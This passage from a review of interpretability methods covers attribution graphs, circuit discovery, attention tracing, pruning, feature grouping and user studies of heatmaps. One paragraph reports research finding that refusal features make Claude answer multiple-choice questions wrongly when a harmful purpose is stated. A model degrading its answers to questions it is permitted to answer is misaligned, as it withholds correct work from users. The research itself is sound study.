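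Meloux and colleagues point out that many of the fixes for these failures so far have been statistical controls, such as random baselines, which researchers could apply everywhere. This is their answer to the objection that the failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They also accept that a network may implement one particular algorithm, whatever a careless analysis finds, but say the evidence must still single out that algorithm. They exempt exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs as this kind of work.

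### Several mechanisms in one dataset

Most circuit studies average their scores over many examples of a task, on the assumption that the model handles all of them in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was remembering which object is in which box. For example, a prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in box D. They searched for circuits containing 5 per cent of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured their faithfulness on each task:

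| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks could not replace each other, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the mixed dataset produced one circuit that scored well for faithfulness on both tasks. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. This circuit was close to a union of two mechanisms. Anyone who read it as a single mechanism would be describing something the model does not do on any individual example, and could not detect the mistake from the faithfulness score.

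A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if a circuit did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation would explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

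The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other. In either case, a failed transfer is better evidence than a difference in edges, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found different edges even between circuits that do the same thing. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which edges matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. They treat the groups as possible mechanisms that still need testing.

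A graph for a single prompt avoids this averaging. If several mechanisms operate on that prompt, as when Claude adds 36 and 59, they can appear as separate paths. Heatmaps averaged over a whole class have the same problem as averaged circuits. If a classifier recognises some birds by their beaks and others by their feet, the average heatmap marks both, although the classifier may never use them together.

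### Why information moved

An attention head computes a score for each pair of token positions, which determines how much weight one position gives to another, and then moves information according to those weights. Most causal graphs freeze these attention weights at their values on the prompt, so they show what information the head moved but not why it came from a particular position.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text. It omits the more interesting step, in which an attention head selected "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

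A second example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Claude correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B beside the second option, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many such prompts and describe their graphs as essentially useless.

A heatmap may show an influence of the first "Aunt" that the frozen graph misses. If someone replaced that word with "Uncle", the model would probably be less likely to write "Sally", so a heatmap made by changing words would mark "Aunt" as important. A heatmap made with ordinary gradients could also pick up this influence, because those gradients pass through the attention scores. Neither heatmap would show that "Aunt" mattered by directing attention. A heatmap made with RelP would not have this advantage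 over the graph, because RelP also freezes the attention weights.

Anthropic researchers developed a partial remedy in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score multiplies numbers from two positions, the one that receives information (the query) and the one that supplies it (the key). If learned features describe both positions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

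score = sum of *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ × *M*ᵢⱼ over all pairs

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of a feature at the query position, *b*ⱼ the activation of a feature at the key position, and *M*ᵢⱼ a number that depends on the head's weights. If the activations are 2 and 3 and *M*ᵢⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. (The full formula also has terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to reproduce.)

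For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two steps. First, one set of heads copied the fact that the previous word was "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which activated features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Then, at the end of the prompt, other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

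In the multiple-choice question, the attention heads that carried the letter responded to a "correct answer" feature on option B. The model's answer changed when the researchers suppressed this feature on B and added it to another option. This is good evidence that the feature guides attention, but it doesn't explain how the model computed that 1945 was correct.

The same method revealed a mechanism that the earlier graphs would have hidden almost completely. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, similar features on the word "banana" gave strong input to the features for the answer, but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour is right, and another set when it is wrong. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

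The remedy has drawbacks. The number of possible chains of attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer to break up the chains. This makes the effects of MLPs on the edges nonlinear, and the edges may be harder to interpret or apply only to the prompt being studied.

The method also explains attention scores, but the weight each position receives depends on the scores of the other positions too. With two positions, a score of 2 gets 88 per cent of the attention if the other score is 0, but 12 per cent if the other score is 4. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require knowing why it didn't attend to another, and researchers still have to look for such reasons by hand.

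Later that year, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied the method to multiple-choice questions that Claude tends to get wrong when the user states a harmful purpose. It traced many of the wrong answers to refusal features that interfere with the heads that normally select the correct option. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, and parts of the interaction involved errors that the features do not explain.

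### Where the tracing stops

Error nodes can end an explanation where it becomes interesting, as they did for the scrambled malware request. The same problem occurred with the question about World War II, which is an ordinary prompt. Kamath and colleagues found that the "correct answer" feature drew on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from the question reached the answer.

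One missing feature can break a long chain. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this risk by shortening the chains, but the shorter chains may not match the network's own steps. As with the chain of seven Copenhagen features, the shorter graph can hide amplification, in which similar features activate each other in turn and the signal grows.

Even where there is no error node, a node's label may explain less than it seems to. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A node labelled "correct answer" can look like a full explanation even when nobody knows what distinguishes it from several similar nodes.

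Heatmaps and graphs of neurons have no error nodes, because researchers can compute both on the original network. For the malware request, a heatmap would still give every scrambled word a score. It could not show how the model recognised the request as harmful, but it could help a reader choose which words to change in a test.

### Units that matter by being inactive

By default, the causal graphs that Ameisen and colleagues use include only active features, so they can omit part of the reason for a model's answer. One example compares prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", a name Claude doesn't recognise. When Claude doesn't know the person, "can't answer" features are active and it declines. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The graph for a Jordan prompt therefore leaves out the "can't answer" features, although their suppression is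 part of why Claude answers. This is a serious gap for studying hallucinations, because Claude may invent an answer when something wrongly suppresses these features.

A tiny network shows why the gradients don't help. Let *k* be 1 for a known name and 0 for an unknown one, and let *h* be the "can't answer" unit:

*h* = ReLU(1 − 2*k*)

*y* = 1 − *h*

For a known name, *h* is 0 and the output *y* is 1, so the model answers. For an unknown name, *h* is 1 and *y* is 0. The model answers only because the name is known, but when *k* is 1, a small change to *k* leaves the unit off and *y* unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, so a graph made from it has no path from *k* to *y*, and a plain gradient heatmap gives *k* a score of zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of *k* = 0 gives *k* the full score of 1, because the calculation passes through the point where the unit switches off.

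Comparing two prompts can bring inactive features back into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and added features that were active on either. This requires a good comparison, because without one there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. They suggested searching for features that would become active after a single ablation, but had not tried it.

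A unit in an image network can respond to the absence of something. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers its activation. They trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green" got positive input from red and blue pixels and negative input from green ones. On an image without green, the lack of green decided the answer, but a heatmap can't mark missing pixels, and integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue ones.

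Their solution is to compute the heatmap for a class on images from other classes. On an image with a green pixel, the heatmap for "no green" gives that pixel a negative score, which shows what the output is sensitive to. For a photograph of an Irish setter, one would compute the "Irish setter" heatmap on photographs of other breeds to see which of their features count against the "Irish setter" class.

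Hesse and colleagues also tested whether this happens in ordinary image classifiers. For each channel near the end of VGG19, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. Random patches lowered the average activation only from 2.98 to 2.68, but patches chosen for activating the channel least lowered it to 0.94. Often, features of one breed suppressed a channel that detected features of a similar breed.

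A causal graph of active units also leaves out connections from inactive units. For example, a unit that detects spaniels is inactive on a photograph of a setter, so the graph has no edge for the inhibition the unit would have caused if active. The network's weights would show the connection, but not whether it mattered for this photograph.

Overlooking the absence of a feature has practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin in which every harmless growth appeared with a coloured patch. During training, they used heatmaps to discourage one classifier from using the patch as a sign that a growth was harmless. It still used the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer, and recognised only 17 per cent of malignant growths shown with a patch. Discouraging the use of both the patch's presence and its absence raised this to 43 per cent.

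### Backup units

Some inactive units matter only when another unit fails. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a backup head adds nothing. Ablating the first head makes the backup add 2, so the logit falls by only 1. A graph of the normal run correctly shows the first head contributing 3, but it does not show the backup or how much the logit would fall after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the hydra effect in 2023.

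Kamath and colleagues believe they saw the same effect in their "Aunt Sally" experiment. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of all attention heads. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads so that those heads could not compensate, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

Ablating a unit with the rest of the network frozen measures how much the unit contributed on the normal run, while ablating it and letting the network respond measures how much the network depends on it. Anyone who plans to disable a behaviour by removing a few units needs the second measurement, because other units may take over. A heatmap also leaves out such backups. If either of two phrases in a prompt would be enough for the answer, deleting one may change nothing, and neither phrase's score shows that the other would take over.

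### From one prompt to the whole network

A graph for one prompt may not describe even a very similar prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised ones. Two graphs can therefore show the same last step without sharing a node, and a person has to decide that the nodes belong together.

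Attention heads pose a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role on the prompt they are studying, but they do not expect that to be its only role. Heads can also behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets, according to a 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread that introduces a tool for examining them.

Using weights instead of the activations on a prompt can give a more general graph. In a transcoder, the direct connection between two features has the same strength for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight. But unrelated features can have large virtual weights between them even if they are never active together, a problem called interference. For a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

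They tried to remove the interference by taking into account how often features are active together:

adjusted weight = *V* × average(*s* × *t*) ÷ average(*t*)

where *V* is the virtual weight, and *s* and *t* are the activations of the source and target features over many texts. If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, however large *V* is. For the game feature, this brought many more related features to the top of the list.

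Multiplying a virtual weight by the source feature's typical activation when the target is active can overstate the connection. A weight of only 0.1 becomes 2 if that activation is 20, so a high rank may reflect two features that occur together more than a strong connection between them. The adjustment also misses inhibition. If a feature for a known name always switches off "can't answer", the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero, even though the connection is working as it should. Virtual weights also omit influence that passes through attention heads.

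Restricting the subject matter works better. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99, most of the connections made sense. Such a graph covers every addition in that range, but building it required a subject where the researchers could test every case. Heatmaps can't be combined into a general account in a similar way, because they contain no internal units that recur from one input to the next.

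## Can people read a graph with hundreds of nodes?

Before pruning, an attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 learned features are active at a typical token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350, which form almost 2.8 million pairs. Not every pair can have an edge, because features can influence only later layers and never earlier tokens. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once. Using neurons instead of features doesn't obviously help, since Llama's graph for the Dallas question had 257 neurons.

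### What pruning costs

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of one graph, for a prompt in which the model abbreviates "International Advanced Security Group". The versions differ only in how much of the total influence on the output the remaining nodes had to have:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
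| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Deleted nodes count as errors in this measure of completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12. The next 82 nodes add about as much, and the last 99 add only 0.04. Most people could probably work through 27 nodes in one sitting, but in a graph that small, about two fifths of the input to the important nodes has no visible source. These figures come from a single short prompt, and the trade-off between size and completeness may be worse for longer ones.

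The pruning program ranks nodes by their influence along every path to the output. Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature A and 0.4 from feature B. A gets half of its input from C and half from D, while B gets all of its input from C. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths gives

influence of C = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

influence of D = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

C has more influence than A (0.6) or B (0.4), but a ranking by direct edges would have left it out because C has no direct edge to the output.

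The program then keeps the highest-ranked nodes until it reaches the threshold. The four influences add up to 2.0, so a threshold of 80 per cent allows 1.6. C and A add up to 1.3, so they stay. Adding B would bring the total to 1.7, so the program removes B, and with it the stronger of C's two routes to the output. A pruned graph can therefore keep an important node but lose its main route to the output, although one node matters much less in a graph of hundreds.

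The total is 2.0 rather than 1 because each path counts once for every feature on it. Keeping 80 per cent of the influence therefore does not mean explaining 80 per cent of the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the influence lost. The program handles edges similarly, multiplying each edge's share by the influence of the node it leads to, so an edge into an unimportant node scores low even if it is that node's only input.

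### Groups that people make

Pruned graphs often contain several nodes that do nearly the same thing. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one supernode, shown as a single box in the diagram.

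They form these groups by hand because the right grouping depends on the claim they want to make. They may group features that fire on similar text, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

Features grouped together for one prompt can have quite different meanings in other prompts. The group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is specific to Texas law and government, which have no bearing on the question. The label on a box therefore describes what the person who grouped the features thinks they have in common on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent the groups are and left that judgment to readers.

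Grouping also hides differences between individual edges, because the arrow between two groups is a weighted average over the members of the receiving group. If the source group supplies 60 per cent of one member's input and none of another's, and the two count equally, the arrow has a weight of 0.3, which is wrong for both members.

Experiments on the original model only partly check these judgements. Even when researchers choose the groups beforehand, as Lindsey and colleagues did, they cannot tell from suppressing a whole group at once whether every member contributes, or whether a different grouping would have done worse.

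Published diagrams are simpler still, because researchers draw only the groups they find interesting. A diagram of how Claude adds 36 and 59 leaves out the features that represent the prompt as being about maths, although Claude needs them to answer with a number at all. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour. Leaving out such features is reasonable when the question is why Claude said 95 instead of 94, but it means that the diagrams people are most likely to read have no completeness score. The diagram of 23 neurons chosen by hand from Llama's 257 has none either. As one remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing similar prompts and leaving out only the features that are active on all of them.

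### How long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, though they say their success rate is difficult to quantify. Their published examples come from the successes. The rate is based on the researchers' own satisfaction rather than a test of whether their accounts were right. It also doesn't measure only readability, since some graphs fail because of error nodes or frozen attention even when people can read them.

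When the method works, they say, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Tests on the original model take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The people who made these estimates had helped develop the method and had studied many graphs, so a newcomer would presumably need longer.

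Each graph explains one token of output. At an hour and a half per graph, reading the graphs for a 200-token reply would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Even experts use interactive tools to read these graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs not particularly useful on their own and consider their interactive viewer one of their most important contributions. It lets a researcher click on a node for details, trace paths from it, and collect the nodes worth keeping in a smaller graph. They warn that the viewer takes some time to learn.

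### Experiments on reading graphs

Researchers in data visualisation have tested how well people read node-link diagrams, which draw a network as dots joined by lines. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues showed 42 computer-generated networks to 22 people with a background in computer science. The networks had 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node. Participants had to find the shortest path between two orange nodes and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure", but they could not click on or highlight any part of the drawing.

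Performance fell quickly as the networks grew. The table gives the size from which more than half of the answers were wrong or "unsure":

| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

When graphs had at least 75 nodes and six edges per node, about 17 per cent of people's answers were right, the rate expected from guessing at random among the six possible answers.

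The researchers also measured pupil size and brain activity as signs of mental effort. Most of these measures rose as the tasks got harder, then fell for the hardest ones. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people had stopped trying. The analysis excluded "unsure" answers, so if this is right, some participants gave up but still chose an answer. People could also give up on an explanation that is too dense, and that would be hard to notice from their answers alone.

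A pruned attribution graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges has 100 edges per node, far more than any graph in this experiment. But finding a shortest path is a different task from explaining a neural network. The nodes in the experiment stood for nothing, and every edge counted equally. Someone studying a causal graph has labels, can follow only the strongest edges, and usually has an interactive viewer. But they must also judge whether the labels are right and whether opposing paths cancel out. The results are good evidence against printing a whole pruned graph and expecting anyone to trace paths through it, but they don't set a maximum size for causal graphs.

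There is little evidence about how well people read larger drawings. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 studies of how people read node-link diagrams. Three quarters of the studies used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 studies with more than 500 nodes, 20 tested interactive tools that extract parts of the graph, so participants mostly did not work with the whole graph at once.

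Showing groups of nodes may help people read a graph. *Node, Node-Link, and Node-Link-Group Diagrams* (2014) compared plain node-link diagrams with ones that also marked groups of nodes as regions. People completed tasks about the network significantly faster when the groups were visible. An earlier study had found the opposite, possibly because its diagrams split some groups into separate regions. Both studies used groups that were already known and kept every node on the screen. These results support supernodes only indirectly, because a supernode hides its members and the grouping may be wrong.

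### Automatic grouping

Two projects in 2026 tried to replace manual grouping with explicit procedures. *ADAG* groups neurons by comparing their profiles of input contributions and output effects. It scores how alike two neurons are:

similarity = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the similarity of their input profiles and *b* that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. The formula therefore separates neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects. This matters because a group whose members push in opposite directions has little effect when someone steers it. In a test with 16 groups, only 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4 per cent for k-means, a standard clustering method. A person still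 has to choose the number of groups.

Language models then describe each group, and a description scores well if a model can predict the group's profile from it. The automatic descriptions scored about the same as human ones for inputs (an average of 0.774 against 0.779) and higher for outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison used eight groups that researchers had already made by hand for the Dallas question. One expert wrote the human descriptions, working from the same data as the models.

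The overall input scores were nearly tied, but individual groups differed widely. The models scored 0.941 against the expert's 0.784 for the Dallas group, but 0.437 against 0.665 for "say Austin". The models had the advantage of choosing the best of 20 attempts. They may have had another on outputs, because the same language model wrote the descriptions and made predictions from them, and it may be better at using its own phrasing. The scores come from only one expert and one circuit. They show that automatic descriptions can be competitive, but not that people would find them equally helpful.

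*ADAG* also automated the grouping, sorting the neurons for a set of state-capital questions into 64 groups. On the Dallas question, switching off one group changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", and switching off another cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent. Most groups had little effect on their own. The published diagram shows only the 50 strongest edges between groups, so the graph still had to be simplified despite the automation. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons that affected how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

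Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group learned features by comparing their activity on four or five related prompts. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on the word "is", which could mean that it detects that word. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital". Fixed rules sort features into four such roles, and features with the same role and name form a group. Readers can look up which rule produced each assignment.

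For the Dallas question, the graph of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, had 1,182 features. The program put 458 of them into eight groups, and the resulting diagram had a completeness of 0.83. A diagram that people made for the same prompt used 21 features in five groups and had a completeness of 0.70. Much of the difference in completeness probably comes from including more than 20 times as many features. Eight groups are almost as easy to read as five, but each contains about 57 features on average, and a reader has to trust that one short name describes them all.

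To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin" to a question about the other state. It did so for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups for Texas and 38 with the human ones. The groups for the other states were automatic in both cases, because people had labelled only the Dallas graph. The intervention worked for only six states with the most influential features in the graph, and for none with random features. A handful of well-chosen features evidently did about as well as a much larger set, so the higher completeness brought little benefit here.

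The results were less consistent for other kinds of question:

| What the model had to name | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| A character's author | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| A product's founder | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| A painter's first name | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

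These success rates come from a lenient test. A swap counted as a success if it worked with any combination of the city, state and capital groups (or their equivalents), and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the first one failed. But the random features had the same advantages, so the labels clearly carry information. Without human groups for the other questions, Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the weak results came from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. They also tuned their rules by hand on a few pilot graphs and did not test how much the results depend on the exact thresholds.

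Some researchers still prefer to group and label nodes by hand. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had human experts do this for a model that reads both images and text. They called human-annotated circuits the most accurate and interpretable, but did not compare them with automatically annotated ones. Their nodes were unusually hard to label because many respond to parts of an image instead of words. To interpret these nodes, the experts needed maps of where the model's image encoder was attending.

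### Can a sentence replace the graph?

One sentence can summarize the Dallas graph: the model identifies that Dallas is in Texas, then names the capital of Texas. This summary is correct but incomplete, and it predicts that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento". The summary and the experiment supporting it are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the model used an intermediate step.

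The sentence leaves out the direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which matter to anyone who wants to stop the model from giving this answer. It also leaves out a feature near the end of the network that lowers the probability of "Austin" where it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. They conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

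A short description is least useful for checking that nothing else influenced an answer. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's low income and postcode, a description that mentions only income is true but leaves out the postcode, which an auditor most needs to know about. The auditor would have to search the graph for other paths, and could still miss one that was missing because of pruning or error nodes.

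The scoring method in *ADAG* suggests that we could find out how much a description leaves out by having someone make predictions from the description alone and comparing them with the real values. *ADAG* does this for one group at a time, using a language model to make the predictions. Neither *ADAG* nor probe prompting scores a description of how the groups act on each other, although those connections are the main thing a causal graph adds to a list of labelled units. A user trial could score such a description by giving people only the short description and asking what the model will answer after a particular group is switched off.

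## Does either format help people predict or correct a model?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, notice its errors or find out that it relies on something irrelevant. To test an explanation, researchers give people one of these tasks and compare those who have the explanation with those who don't, because people often do fairly well without help. Whether people can still see the explanation while answering also matters, since a heatmap can reveal the model's answer without helping anyone understand how the model works.

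Several large trials from 2021 and 2022 tested heatmaps on photographs. The classifiers they used are now old, and the results may not carry over to heatmaps of text.

### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn how a classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs along with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting. Another group studied with heatmaps of whatever stands out in a photograph, computed without the classifier, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay closer attention.

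There were three tasks, each with about 240 online participants after screening. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. It was right on only half of the photographs, so people who simply named the animal would do no better than chance. Another task used leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard classifier often confuses. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests:

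| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM's 20-point gain on huskies and wolves is large for only 15 examples. SmoothGrad also helped significantly on that task, and both SmoothGrad and plain gradients helped significantly on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

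Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which regions of an image matter to the classifier but not which features of those regions. Heat on snow is easy to interpret, but heat on a fox's ear could mean that the classifier responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. Heatmaps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways too, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

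Methods that did better in deletion tests were, if anything, less useful to people, so a method with a good deletion score still needs to be tested with users. Faithfulness may matter even so, because deletion tests measure it poorly and a faithful heatmap can be too complicated to learn from.

### Deciding whether the model is right

Predicting a classifier's answer is different from deciding whether to believe it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, several on Grad-CAM heatmaps for a bird species classifier. They left out the species' names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

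When participants saw one prediction at a time with its heatmap, they thought 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions were correct, but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it shows that heatmaps didn't prevent people from accepting wrong answers, but not whether heatmaps caused them to.

In another task, people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and were asked to choose the correct species. They chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But when Kim and colleagues asked which species the classifier had chosen, people answered correctly in 53.6 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

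The heatmaps therefore revealed something about the classifier's choice but almost nothing about whether it was a mistake. This is to be expected even of a faithful heatmap, because it shows which evidence the classifier used, not whether that evidence was good. Someone who knows nothing about birds can't tell that a patch of feathers misled the classifier.

Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for high-risk ones. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they learned their own scores.

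### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

People often recommend heatmaps for checking whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models they had trained to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a signal if adding that signal to other images changed the model's answer to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time.

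In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
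|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

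Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people with heatmaps rated the shortcut model one point lower than people with no explanation did, and rated the sound model the same. The heatmaps seem to have made them suspicious of the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. With the warning, people with heatmaps gave the same median ratings as without it, 4 for the sound model and 3 for the shortcut model, so the warning didn't make them more likely to reject the shortcut model.

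A heatmap can also make a sound model look faulty. The researchers compared heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the sound model. Large blank areas may have raised both scores, but anyone who saw the sound model's heatmaps could easily have concluded that it was using the tag.

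Someone looking for an unknown shortcut also has to look at images that contain it, since a heatmap can't highlight a hospital's label on an X-ray that doesn't have one. Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect than tags, even for people who knew what to look for, because the blur isn't a separate object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimism. It proposes a measure of how well different kinds of explanation reveal an unknown shortcut, and its subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective". Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the relevant information, but people may still overlook it.

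### Sixty-eight studies of heatmaps

The mixed results of these trials are typical. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of image heatmaps from 52 publications. Heatmaps improved people's performance in some studies, but quite often they had no effect, and in some studies they made people do worse.

Heatmaps helped more often with tasks about the model, such as predicting its answers or detecting a bias, than with tasks about the image, such as identifying what it showed. They usually helped with tasks about the model only when the model was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the model was right.

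This pattern makes sense if heatmaps draw people's attention to the model's reasons. Someone studying the model can notice that a wrong answer came from a strange part of the picture, but someone trying to identify a bird will tend to follow the model, which helps only if the model is right. The bird studies fit the second half of the pattern.

Results across the studies depended surprisingly little on the heatmap method, but a great deal on whom the heatmap users were compared with. Müller cites an earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues of many kinds of explanation. The review found that people who had an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people working alone, but no better than people who had only the AI's answer. Comparing heatmap users with unassisted people can therefore make a benefit of the AI's answers look like a benefit of the heatmap.

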